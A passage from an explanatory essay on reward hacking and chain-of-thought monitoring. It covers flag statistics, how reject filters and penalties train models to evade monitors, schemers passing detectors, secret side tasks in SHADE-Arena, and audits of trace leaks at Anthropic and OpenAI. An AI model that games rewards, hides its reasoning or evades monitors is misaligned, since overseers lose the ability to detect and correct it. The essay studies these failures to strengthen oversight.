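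These numbers look tiny partly because there is little uncertainty to remove when 98% of runs are harmless. The total is 0.098 nats, and the verdicts remove about 11%, 6% and 0.1% of it. The noisiest monitor therefore provides nearly 60 times as much information as the quiet one. A better monitor might extract more from any of the three versions.

Ranking the models by the monitor's accuracy would have put them in the wrong order. With 2% of runs bad, the monitor's accuracy is 95.2% on the evading model, 94.9% on the version repaired with the constraint and 79.4% on the version repaired without it. A monitor that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate on all three. When bad runs are rare, accuracy mostly measures how rarely the monitor raises a false alarm.

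*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes a metric that avoids this problem by multiplying recall by the share of harmless runs that the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor that never flags scores zero. The evading model scores 0.01, the version repaired with the constraint scores 0.36, and the one repaired without it scores 0.44. The order of the two repaired versions is reversed because the metric doesn't account for how rare bad runs are. It works reasonably well for comparing models across many tests, but an operator who has to act on individual flags should also look at the likelihood ratio.

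### What the comparison rests on

The advantage of the constrained repair seems fairly solid. Its rates are averages over five training runs, and the unconstrained repair's are averages over three. If both its rates were one standard error worse, the constrained repair's ratio would fall from 9.6 to 6.4, which is still above the 5.1 that the unconstrained repair would reach, up from 2.7, with both its rates one standard error better.

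Recall could also have risen only because the repaired models kept the hacks that were easiest to catch. Anwar and colleagues checked this by looking at just one kind of hack, code that compares its input with a visible test, which made up 97% of the evading model's hacks. The monitor caught 1.4% of these in the evading model and 42.4% after the constrained repair, so the same kind of hack had become much easier to detect from the trace.

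The 2% figure is an assumption. In the experiment, 86.3% of the evading model's runs were hacks, compared with 10.7% after the unconstrained repair and 26.6% after the constrained one. These differences make it misleading to compare the raw shares of flags that were correct, which were 75% (9 of 12) for the evading model and 77% for the constrained repair. The evading model's flags were mostly correct only because most of its runs were hacks.

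Likelihood ratios allow a fairer comparison because, as the clinical guide *Likelihood ratios* explains, they don't depend on how common the condition is. If 10% of runs were bad, a flag would imply a 5%, 23% or 52% chance of a hack, in the order of the table, and the ranking would stay the same. This assumes the monitor would catch rare hacks as often as common ones, which may be too optimistic if the hacks that remain in a real system are subtler.

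A more serious limitation is that both noisier versions had been trained against the monitor and then repaired. The comparison therefore shows that a noisy trace can be more useful than a quiet one, but not how useful the trace would have been if nobody had ever optimised it. The Python runs with only an output reward come closer to that case, but so few of them were harmless that the published accuracy is compatible with any false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. The likelihood ratio of those flags could therefore be anything from slightly below 1 upwards. The rates for METR's detector are more encouraging, implying a ratio of 26 on models that METR had not trained against it, but they are for detecting the use of clues, and hacks may be harder to detect.

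A likelihood ratio applies only to the model it was measured on. The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with an imaginary test for whether a model is aligned, meaning roughly that it has the goals its developers intended. Only 10% of the developer's training ideas produce aligned models, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. By Bayes' rule, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the developer trains the model to pass, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass, the author expects a passing model's chance of being aligned to stay near 10%. The author concedes that this is a guess about how training would go and doesn't follow from the mathematics. The results from the evading model make it plausible, and an operator who kept using the old ratio after such training would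 trust a clean result far too much.

### When noise costs more than it is worth

False alarms use up attention, and the two repaired versions show how quickly they can multiply. In 10,000 runs with 200 hacks, the monitor would raise about 457 flags after the constrained repair, 75 of them correct, and about 2,079 after the unconstrained repair, 109 of them correct. The unconstrained repair would therefore find 34 more hacks but raise 1,622 more flags, or about one hack for every 47 extra flags, compared with one in 50 from picking runs at random.

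The blood-sugar test in Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh has the same problem. When doctors lower the threshold for a positive result from 98 to 93 mg/dL, the test detects 81% of people with diabetes instead of 60%, but it also flags 23% of people without diabetes instead of 5%. A result between the two thresholds has a likelihood ratio of only 1.17. The monitor comparison is less exact because it involves different models, but it has a similar lesson for operators, which is that a noisy monitor can be much better than a silent one even when most of its additional flags are nearly worthless.

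Some flags that count as false alarms are still worth having. In one training run with another variant of the repair, the false-alarm rate reached 25.6%. Many of the traces stated a plan to special-case the visible tests, and the monitor flagged them, but the code then failed even those tests. The experiment counted these attempts as harmless because the hack hadn't worked, but an operator who wants to know what the model was trying to do would probably still want them flagged.

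Noise within the trace also has drawbacks. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that wordy traces make weaker models worse at oversight and take people more mental effort to read. The extra words may also contain nothing useful. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded the evading model only for writing longer traces, average length rose from 53 tokens to 233. Recall rose only to 3.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%, so the likelihood ratio of a flag was just 1.3. The constrained repair produced traces of almost the same length (237 tokens) but a ratio of 9.6.

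Even an informative trace can be hard to use if readers can't tell which parts matter. Du and colleagues found that capable language models identified important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the limit set by the precision of the measurements. A model trained specifically for the task came close to that limit on traces that ended in wrong answers, but remained far from it on traces that ended in correct ones. This is a concern for monitoring because a successful hack also ends in an answer that the grader accepts.

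Even a trace that nobody has graded may contain no useful signal to protect. In the Lean environment, where the model translated mathematical statements into code, a monitor caught between 1% and 19% of hacks after training with only an output reward, although the traces scored a perfect 4 for legibility. Researchers who inspected samples from the Lean and mathematics environments found what looked like genuine reasoning, including correct intermediate steps, followed by an answer that exploited the grader.

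Traces can be wrong even when the model has no reason to disguise its reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied grade-school mathematics with no monitor and no pressure on how the trace looked. Correct answers still often came with invalid traces, and more often on harder problems. The necessity argument doesn't solve this problem, because a model may need its trace to reach the answer even if the derivation a monitor reads in it is wrong.

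## Choosing what a flag may trigger, from automatic rejection to repairing the task

Even when an operator keeps the monitor out of the reward, several obvious ways of using its flags still let its verdicts influence later models. The table ranks seven uses from most to least influence.

| Use of the flag | What later weights receive | How harm would show |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | A verdict on every attempt, throughout training | Flags fall while hidden tests still catch hacks |
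| Discarding flagged runs and fine-tuning on the rest | A verdict on every run in the batch | The next batch draws few flags, but audits of passed runs still find hacks |
| Filtering data for the next model | The same verdicts, in a different model | The new model hacks silently from early in its reinforcement learning |
| Choosing checkpoints or settings by flag rate | One choice among a few candidates | The chosen model draws few flags, but recall on known bad runs is poor |
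| Repairing the task or grader | A changed task, with no verdict on any trace | Outcome checks keep finding faults that no trace mentioned |
| Blocking or re-sampling with frozen weights | Nothing, unless someone trains on the transcripts | Incidents lead back to runs that passed |
| Human review | Nothing, unless the reviewers' decisions feed a use higher up | Flags fall after someone tunes the model to shorten the queue |

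Counting bits gives a rough idea of the gaps in the ranking. Picking one of eight checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training) conveys at most three bits about the monitor. Verdicts on 10,000 runs, of which the monitor flags 6.5%, convey up to about 3,500 bits. A penalty in a training run like those of Wong and colleagues, with 256 attempts in each of 400 steps, uses over 100,000 verdicts, and most of them concern a model that earlier verdicts have already changed. These figures are upper bounds on how much a model could learn about the monitor and don't measure the damage. The ranking also depends on how intensively someone applies each use. An automated search through thousands of settings, with each choice guided by the latest flag rates, would rank much nearer the top.

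### Four responses to the same flag

The table below compares the main training options on the four kinds of run from the median function example. As before, it gives each run's distance from the group's mean reward. "Repair" here means adding a list of even length to the grader's tests.

| Run | Ignore the flag | Penalise | Discard the flagged run | Repair the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.33 | +0.75 |
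| Honest failure | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.67 | −0.25 |
| Admitted hack | +0.25 | −0.5 | Not used | −0.25 |
| Silent hack | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.33 | −0.25 |

A penalty applies automatically to every attempt and sometimes reduces hacking, but it rewards the silent hack as much as the honest success. Discarding the flagged run does too, though the silent hack's reward is then 0.33 above the mean instead of 0.5, and training doesn't actively discourage the admission. Only repairing the task rewards the honest success more than both hacks. It also gives the two hacks the same reward, so the model gains nothing by leaving the line about even lists out of its trace.

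Wong and colleagues compared penalties with discarding, which they call screening. A model can evade a probe that reads its activations either by exploiting mistakes the probe already makes or by shifting its activations so that the probe stops responding. Discarding prevented the shift, but the model still learned to hack by exploiting the existing mistakes. With language-model judges, discarding brought no benefit. Those judges read only the model's outputs, but they are closer to a trace monitor than a probe is, so there is little reason to expect discarding to be much safer than a penalty when the monitor reads traces.

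### Why a reject filter becomes a training target

Suppose a model produces 10,000 runs, of which 2% are bad, and the monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The monitor flags 160 of the 200 bad runs and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Automatically rejecting all 650 leaves 9,350 runs, of which 40, or about 0.43%, are bad. This cuts the share of bad runs by almost four fifths but also discards one in twenty of the harmless runs.

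But the monitor passed the traces of all 40 bad runs. If the developer fine-tunes the model on the accepted runs (trains it to imitate them), any misbehaviour the model learns from them will be in a form that this monitor misses.

In the notation used earlier, fine-tuning on the accepted runs starts by moving the model's parameters in the direction

E[ A(x, z) · ( ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z) ) ]

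where A is 1 if the monitor passes the trace and 0 if it flags it. This is the formula for training on a reward, with A in place of R. The developer never wrote a penalty, but A depends on the trace, so the filter has become a trace reward.

If the fine-tuned model reproduced the accepted runs exactly, and the monitor always gave the same verdict on the same trace, 0.43% of the new runs would be bad and the monitor would flag none of them. The flag rate would drop from 6.5% to zero, but about a fifth of the original misbehaviour would remain, and filtering again would remove none of it. Real fine-tuning is less exact, and a monitor whose mistakes are partly random would also let through some traces that openly admit misbehaviour. Even so, the drop in the flag rate would exaggerate the improvement.

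A remainder of 0.43% may be too small to matter if training stops there, but further reinforcement learning with a faulty grader can multiply a small remainder. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with the code that checked the answers, so a model could pass by rewriting the check. They first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the check. About 1.2% of these were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hadn't learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but after this fine-tuning, the same kind of reinforcement learning raised its hacking rate to over 96%.

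When the team checked the arithmetic and removed the hacks before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout. The model also reached a genuine success rate of about 78%, the highest of any condition. This is a good reason to filter on outcomes wherever the developer can check them. An outcome filter removes both silent and admitted hacks, and the developer has to check a fixed dataset only once.

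The experiment doesn't show what 0.43% contamination would do. Llama-3.1-8B never started hacking even after the contaminated fine-tuning, and in tests on smaller models, hacking emerged more slowly and was mostly less frequent at 5% contamination than at 10% or 20%. The hacks were also blatant file edits, which a simple before-and-after comparison would catch. But a developer who filters by trace and then trains against a faulty grader is relying on the remaining hacks being too few for hacking to spread, and Khalifa and colleagues show that slightly over 1% can be enough.

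Outcome filters also have a weakness, because a run with an honest result can still contain a lot of reasoning about hacking. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on coding tasks in which one visible test was wrong. An instruction encouraged the model to special-case its code to pass, and it did so 28% of the time. The researchers kept only the honest solutions and fine-tuned the model on them, without the instruction in the training prompts. The model then hacked more than before. About a third of the retained traces stated an intention to pass the tests.

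Hacking fell when the researchers kept the original instruction in the training prompts, so training on runs with the prompts that produced them is a simpler remedy than filtering by trace. Filtering out every trace that discusses the tests would also remove many runs in which the model considered a hack and decided against it. A model trained on the remaining runs might simply consider hacks less openly.

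Data for a new model raises the same problem, and the developer may also have lost track of which filters shaped it. In *Countdown-Code*, for example, one company's model wrote the solutions and other companies' models learned from them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that is fairly open to using monitors in training, lists the option of filtering a finished model's runs and training another model on the rest. It notes that MacDiarmid and colleagues still found reward hacking and misalignment in the second model. The essay suggests that this could be subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another's traits from text that shows no sign of them. A new model may also learn from old traces to leave things out, so it is worth recording which monitor, if any, filtered each batch of data.

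### Choosing between finished models

Selecting among finished models weakens a monitor less than training against it does, because no model is trained to pass. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with the imaginary developer mentioned earlier, whose training ideas work 10% of the time and whose test is 90% accurate. The developer now discards any model that fails and trains another with a new idea picked at random. This samples fairly from the models that would pass, so the 50% chance that a passing model is aligned now holds. However, only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs five or six complete training runs on average to get one.

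Even perfectly fair selection changes the mix of models that remain. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* gives an example in which 60% of candidate models scheme (pursue hidden aims of their own) in ways the monitor can detect, 30% are aligned, and at most 10% scheme undetectably. If that last figure is exactly 10% and the developer discards every detectable schemer, 75% of the remaining candidates are aligned and 25% are undetectable schemers. The chances of getting an aligned model and of getting an undetectable schemer, the worst kind, both rise by a factor of 2.5. Deploying one of the remaining candidates is clearly better than deploying a detectable schemer without a monitor, but it may not be better than deploying nothing.

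The arithmetic also assumes that each new training run is an independent draw. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the validation essay, calls this very unrealistic in a footnote, because successive runs share data, methods and often the same people's ideas. Each failure is therefore evidence that the developer's other ideas are worse than they seemed, so a model that passes after ten failures deserves less trust than one that passes on the first try. The reply also recommends using the failures to learn which training ideas to drop, instead of drawing again at random. This is sensible, and probably what most developers would do, but it also lets the monitor's results influence later models more.

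Flag rates are a particularly bad basis for choosing a checkpoint. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested checkpoints of an OLMo model that other researchers had trained on reward hacking, and measured how often the model switched to a different software library after a nudge in the context. Over 1,200 training steps, the share of runs with a switch fell from 41% to 22%, and the share of switches that the monitor detected fell from 75% to 25%.

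Per 100 runs, that means the monitor caught about 31 switches at the start and missed 10. At the end it caught 5 or 6 and missed 16 or 17. Someone choosing a checkpoint by its flags would have seen them fall by more than 80% and picked the last one, which had roughly 60% more undetected switches than the first. The samples were small, and the paper presents the results only as an illustration. For a GPT-OSS model in the same test, detection stayed between 88% and 94%.

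Korbak and colleagues suggest using checkpoints in almost the opposite way, by going back to an earlier one if monitorability degrades during training. The developer has to measure the share of known bad runs that the monitor catches, and going back loses whatever the model has learned since the earlier checkpoint. This method selects for models whose misbehaviour is visible, whereas choosing by flag rate can select for models that misbehave undetected.

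### Filtering a model whose weights stay fixed

The same 80% recall and 5% false-alarm rate look much better in deployment, where the monitor only decides which responses reach the user. The 40 bad runs it misses still do harm, but the model isn't trained on them, so the monitor stays as accurate on the same kind of work. Users also lose the 490 harmless responses that the monitor blocks by mistake.

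Re-sampling, or having the model try again whenever the monitor flags a run, avoids most of that drawback. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when new attempts require few resources. In the example, each request needs 1.07 attempts on average. With a more sensitive monitor that has 95% recall and a 30% false-alarm rate, each request would need about 1.5 attempts, but the share of bad responses would fall from 0.43% to 0.15%.

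These averages can mislead because bad runs tend to cluster on particular tasks. Suppose the model hacks in 90% of attempts at one task, perhaps because no honest solution exists within the time allowed. With the original monitor and blocking alone, 18 of every 100 requests for this task end in an undetected hack, about 10 get an honest response and the rest get nothing. If the model instead retries until something passes, every request gets a response, but about 65 of every 100 are undetected hacks, because each retry is another chance for the monitor to miss one. It is safer to cap retries and treat repeated flags on one task as a reason to examine the task.

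The delivered responses also give a misleading picture of the model. None of them were flagged, and an operator would have to check about 230 on average to find a bad one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the operator would need a random sample of about 700, checked by some method other than the monitor. The transcripts also need a label saying they were filtered. Otherwise, someone may train on the delivered responses months later because they seem clean, which would turn the frozen filter into the reject filter described above.

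Having people review the flags instead doesn't change the model's weights, and reviewers can find explanations that an automatic filter would discard. But in this example, they would have to read 650 flagged runs to find 160 bad ones, and they wouldn't see the 40 bad runs that the monitor missed.

### Repairing the task, and what the repair selects for

When a flag reveals that the tests for the median function use only lists of odd length, the obvious response is to fix the tests. This deals with the cause, but it takes engineering time, and someone has to understand the hack well enough to prevent it without making another possible. Wong and colleagues found no intervention that fully removed hacking without hurting performance, and concluded that monitoring can't replace careful design of the training tasks. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* likewise says that changing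 the training process in response to the evidence should ideally come before any training against the monitor.

Repairing tasks also selects for misbehaviour that the monitor misses. Korbak and colleagues warn that using traces to find and patch faulty tasks might put "evolutionary pressure" on traces across many training runs. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, extends the argument to choosing training methods and model designs based on the monitor's results.

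Suppose a training set has 100 exploitable faults, and models tend to mention what they are doing when they exploit 70 of them, but not the other 30. The developer reads the traces and repairs the 70. The next model has far fewer ways to hack, and no reward has taught it to leave hacks out of its reasoning. But the only hacks that can still earn reward are the ones models don't mention. The monitor's recall on those is close to zero, so a developer who looks only at traces would conclude that the tasks are clean.

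So far only the mix of faults has changed, and the models are no more secretive than before, but they could become so in two ways. First, training now reinforces hacking only where the model doesn't mention it, which might make silent hacking more habitual. Second, if the developer keeps whichever data and settings came with the fewest flags, it will tend to select models that reveal less. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises a similar concern, that selecting against the reward hacking a developer observes may push models toward misbehaviour that is more likely to go undetected.

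It is unclear how strong this pressure is. Korbak and colleagues say only that it might arise, and Schulz gives an argument without an experiment. The harm from leaving a known fault in place is much better documented. In *Countdown-Code*, the faulty check led to hacks on the arithmetic puzzles and also on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. There, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that gamed the visible tests rose from 3% to 38% over the course of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some models also stopped solving puzzles they had previously solved honestly. Leaving the 70 faults in place would keep the monitor's recall high, but only by giving the model constant practice at hacking.

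Developers should therefore repair the faults they find and try to find those that traces don't reveal. *Countdown-Code* shows that this can take little effort when every hack involves editing a file, since an automatic comparison of the files catches them all. Hidden tests can catch code that passes only the visible tests. *Is it thinking or cheating?* (2025) proposes a method called TRACE for detecting hacks that the model doesn't mention, such as copying an answer that has leaked into a problem's ID number. According to Khalifa and colleagues, TRACE cuts the trace short at successive points to measure how much reasoning the model needed. It detected hacks better than a monitor that read the traces' content.

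It also helps to repair the whole class of fault, not just the example in the flag. Adding an even-length list fixes only the median task, but giving every coding task new hidden tests would also fix many of the 30 faults that nobody had mentioned.

The faulty versions are also worth keeping in a test set that no model ever trains on. Testing a later model on them shows whether it exploits the old faults but mentions doing so less often than earlier models did. If it still mentions its exploits as often, a fall in flags during training probably happened because different faults remain in the training tasks.

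## Checking a training run for accidental grading of the trace

A developer can decide never to grade traces and still do it by mistake. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally graded traces when training several models.

The mistake is easy to make because a large training run combines many environments (tasks packaged with the code that grades them), and the code in each one determines what its grader sees. Suppose someone adds a language model to the median task to rate the quality of the submitted function. If the code sends this grader the whole transcript by mistake, the grader will also read the line about skipping the even case and will probably lower the score, which penalises the model for the admission.

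### Anthropic's leaks

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reported an error of this kind in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time. Reward code had access to the trace in about 8% of episodes (attempts at a task). All the affected episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, or a small set of science and engineering tasks. The reward code sometimes included preference models, which predict how much people will like a response. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

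Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, lists two earlier cases. A separate technical error had exposed traces in less than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. For Claude Opus 4, the cause seems to have been that people at Anthropic hadn't settled whether to keep traces away from the reward. Outsiders' questions revealed this during the work for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

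Anthropic had found more leaks by August, when its *Risk Report* (2026) appeared. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's new estimates of the share of training episodes with a leaked trace: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, perhaps because the new estimates count only episodes that Anthropic then trained on. But the estimates are lower bounds, and the company admitted that it had thought almost all the leaks were gone and then discovered more.

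### OpenAI's leaks

OpenAI made its disclosure on 7 May 2026. According to a news summary, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, the affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not on the list.

The fullest outside account is Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which discusses a draft that OpenAI shared before publication. Some of the language models that graded transcripts could read the traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI found the problem by building a system that automatically detects training on traces and running it on past training runs.

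In its earlier piece on Anthropic, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its traces free of such pressure, and had heard that people at OpenAI were putting a lot of effort into it. That effort evidently wasn't enough until someone automated the check.

### Reading a sample of grader inputs

The simplest audit is to read what the graders received. Redwood Research suggests taking 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward function or reward model. An environment's documentation describes what its author meant to send, which may differ from what was sent.

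If a share p of episodes has the fault, the chance that n random samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the leaks that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed. It also includes a share of 0.1%, because Webull reports that Anthropic's new controls are meant to bring leakage below that level.

| Case | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples catch it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
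|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April estimate | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview, August estimate | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | 213 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | about 1,100 |
| Opus 4.6, August estimate | 0.2% | 18% | about 1,500 |
| Anthropic's target | 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| Opus 4.6, earlier error | 0.01% at most | 1% at most | at least 30,000 |

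An afternoon of reading would almost certainly have exposed the fault in Mythos Preview. Redwood estimated that noticing the problem one generation earlier, in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, should have taken a few person-hours. The August estimate of 0.2% suggests this was too optimistic for Opus 4.6, because at that rate someone reading 100 random samples would have missed the fault about four times in five.

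Sampling by environment is much more likely to find a fault. If a fault in an environment's code exposes the trace every time that code runs, a single input from that environment reveals it, however rarely the environment comes up in training. A developer with 500 environments could read one input from each in about a day, at a minute apiece. Environments with more than one grader need a sample for each grader. This method can still miss faults that occur only some of the time, for example when a grader fails and the code falls back on a different one.

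Sampling more heavily from the parts of training that matter most also helps. Redwood suggests this for the end of a run, where the earlier Opus 4.6 error was concentrated. Suppose a fault affects 0.01% of all episodes, all in the last 1% of training. It then affects 1% of the episodes in that stretch, so 100 samples from there would catch it 63% of the time, and 300 would catch it 95% of the time.

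These odds assume that the reader recognises every exposed trace in the sample. Someone who doesn't know that graders shouldn't see traces may find one in a grader's input and not realise anything is wrong, and Redwood suspects that this sort of miscommunication may have played a part at Anthropic. If the reader notices only half of the exposed traces, the chance of catching the GPT-5.4 Thinking fault with 100 samples drops from 78% to 53%.

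A clean sample therefore rules out only the more widespread faults. A careful reader of 100 random inputs would miss a fault affecting 3% of episodes just 5% of the time. The fault in GPT-5.4 Thinking affected half that share, 1.5%, and the same reader would miss a fault of that size 22% of the time.

### Changing the trace and nothing else

Reading a grader's inputs shows whether it received the trace, but not whether the trace affected the score. A grader that receives the whole transcript is harmless if it only runs unit tests on the submitted function. A reward can also depend on the trace even if no grader receives its text, for example if a script subtracts points for the total number of tokens in the run.

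To test for both cases, Redwood Research proposes changing only the trace in a random episode and recomputing the reward. An output reward R(x, y) does not depend on the trace z, so replacing z with another trace z′ should leave the reward unchanged. If the grader is deterministic code, even one difference proves there is a fault.

Language models used as graders are harder to test because their scores vary even when the input stays the same. The developer needs to measure this noise by grading the same input repeatedly, then check whether changing the trace moves the score by more than the noise would. Suppose the grader scores from 1 to 10, and repeated scores for one input have a standard deviation of one point. Detecting an average shift of a tenth of a point (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level) takes about 1,600 pairs of scores, and detecting a shift of a hundredth of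 a point takes about 157,000.

Swapping in a trace from another run shows whether the grader responds to traces in general, but it may reveal nothing about a grader that ignores most of the trace and reacts strongly to an admission of misconduct. A more useful test for oversight would insert a line like the one about skipping the even case into ordinary episodes, and delete such lines from episodes that already contain them. If the grader's scores fall after the insertions and rise after the deletions, the training run is penalising the evidence that a monitor needs. This test also needs far fewer pairs than a test of random changes, because the edits produce a large effect wherever the grader is sensitive to admissions.

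### Scanning every run and naming an owner

Small faults are best found by software, which can compare every grader's input with the trace from the same episode and report any long passage that occurs in both. A fault that affects 0.01% of a billion episodes exposes 100,000 traces, yet a person reading 100 samples would almost certainly miss it, while a search of every episode would find it easily. The search will raise some false alarms where the model repeats part of its reasoning in its answer. It will also miss any trace that another program has summarised before grading, so the tests that change the trace are still worth running.

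A scan is much more useful at the start of training than after release. OpenAI's system found the leaks after the affected models were out, when the company could only study the damage. An earlier scan would have let it fix the grader before releasing them. Redwood Research points out that an early audit is harder because a company may not have a representative sample of its environments until it has trained a production model on them. A developer can partly solve this by running a few episodes in each new environment before adding it to the training mix. Anthropic already evaluated its environments for reward hacks and mismatches between prompts and rewards before training, so it could add a check for exposed traces to that step.

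It would be safer still for shared code to remove the trace from every transcript before the transcript reaches an environment's own code. The trace would then be exposed only if someone deliberately requested it.

Someone also has to be responsible for these checks. Redwood, writing from outside Anthropic, speculates that many groups there were building environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the trace, and that nobody was responsible for making sure none did. That would fit a fault confined to three kinds of task. The Opus 4 case gives a different reason to put someone in charge, since no audit can enforce a policy that people understand differently. That person should write down which graders, if any, may see traces, and make sure that whoever reads the samples knows the rule.

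The owner also needs the authority to stop a run. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process takes a couple of person-weeks, which is tiny compared with the effort of retraining a large model. According to thezvi, Anthropic discovered another bug while training the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bug was teaching the model to commit some of the misbehaviour it was supposed to learn to report. Anthropic fixed it and restarted training from before the faulty data, even though the fix alone had largely corrected the behaviour.

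A developer that keeps an affected model should at least record which episodes had the fault and which later models are trained on that model's transcripts. Otherwise a later team may treat the lack of suspicious reasoning in the model's traces as normal.

### Whether the traces got worse

Redwood Research describes several ways OpenAI looked for damage. OpenAI compared graders that were given the trace with graders that weren't. They agreed about as often as two graders without the trace whose prompts differed slightly. OpenAI's monitorability score, which comes from Guan and colleagues' paper, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score didn't change, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

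OpenAI then deliberately applied pressure to traces in experiments, for example to make them sound more confident, and measured how much training it took to change them. Various amounts of training weren't enough to do so. All but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

This is decent evidence against a large effect. A grader that routinely marked down suspicious traces would have disagreed noticeably with one that couldn't see them, and a model that had broadly learned to hide its reasoning would probably have scored worse.

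Anthropic tests models on SHADE-Arena, where a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When earlier models wrote long traces, they almost never succeeded. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, which Anthropic called a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes. In April, the company considered it plausible that the exposed traces had contributed. By August, according to thezvi, it believed the exposure had substantially damaged monitorability in Mythos Preview, though it saw no sign that the traces had become less faithful.

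It is hard to tell whether exposure caused this, because Mythos Preview also differs from its predecessors in other ways. It is much more capable than Opus 4.6, and greater capability alone could make a model better at keeping a secret. On Minimal-LinuxBench, a second test of the same kind, it did slightly better or slightly worse than Opus 4.6 depending on the setting. Mythos Preview had a far larger share of exposed episodes (5.1%, compared with 0.2% for Opus 4.6), as one would expect if exposure were the cause, but two models are too few to show a relationship. Training the same model again without the leak, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant, would be a much better test.

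### Why weak pressure is hard to rule out

Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Learning that OpenAI had trained on traces made the reviewer more worried about deploying the affected models, and OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of that extra worry. This does not mean there is an 80% chance that the traces are fine. The reviewer tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning concerning things, such as a desire for power.

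The remaining worry is that the grader comparison could miss small effects. The reviewer thinks two blind graders with different prompts might plausibly disagree 3% of the time. If so, access to the trace could change the verdict in another 1% of cases without anyone noticing. For a more sensitive measure, the reviewer suggests averaging the difference between the scores of graders with and without access over many prompts, then dividing by the standard deviation of the reward.

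An average can hide a rare but consistent penalty. The reviewer imagines that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the episodes that the affected grader scored, and that the grader lowered the reward only in those episodes. Since this grader scored 1.5% of all episodes, the penalty would affect 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or 15 in every million. (The review gives the product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too large.) The model could gradually learn to stop mentioning these goals while the rest of its traces stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change.

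A rate of fifteen in a million would be negligible in a small experiment, but these training runs are enormous. The reviewer guesses that this one might have involved ten trillion tokens. If episodes averaged 10,000 tokens, that would be a billion episodes, and 15,000 of them would have penalised an admission. Wong and colleagues' models learned to evade their monitors in runs of about 100,000 attempts. The pressure in the imagined case is weaker, but not weak enough to ignore safely.

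The other 98.5% of episodes wouldn't necessarily undo the effect either. The grader can't see the trace in those episodes, so it can't reward the model for mentioning its goals. If the model doesn't need to mention them to complete its task, nothing in those episodes offsets even a slight penalty.

All this assumes that many weak updates add up to the same change as a few strong ones. The reviewer estimated that if the trace's effect on the reward varies only one ten-thousandth as much as the reward itself, training on N episodes changes traces about as much as training on N/10,000 episodes in which the trace alone determines the reward. Simple training methods with small learning rates should behave this way. The reviewer knew of no strong evidence to the contrary, but suspected that teams training the largest models know much more about it. The reviewer also thought that even the scaled-down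 amount of training might exceed the amount in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. Correcting the multiplication weakens that claim, but it may still hold for a run of this size.

OpenAI's experiments with deliberate pressure partly answer the question, because they involved more affected samples than the released models did. But a model may learn to sound confident much faster or slower than it learns to stop mentioning a rare goal, so the reviewer wanted OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties more like the latter. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) may give a more general answer. It proposes a way to measure how strongly different training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers work at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, so they may be able to test it on the kind of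 training where the question matters.

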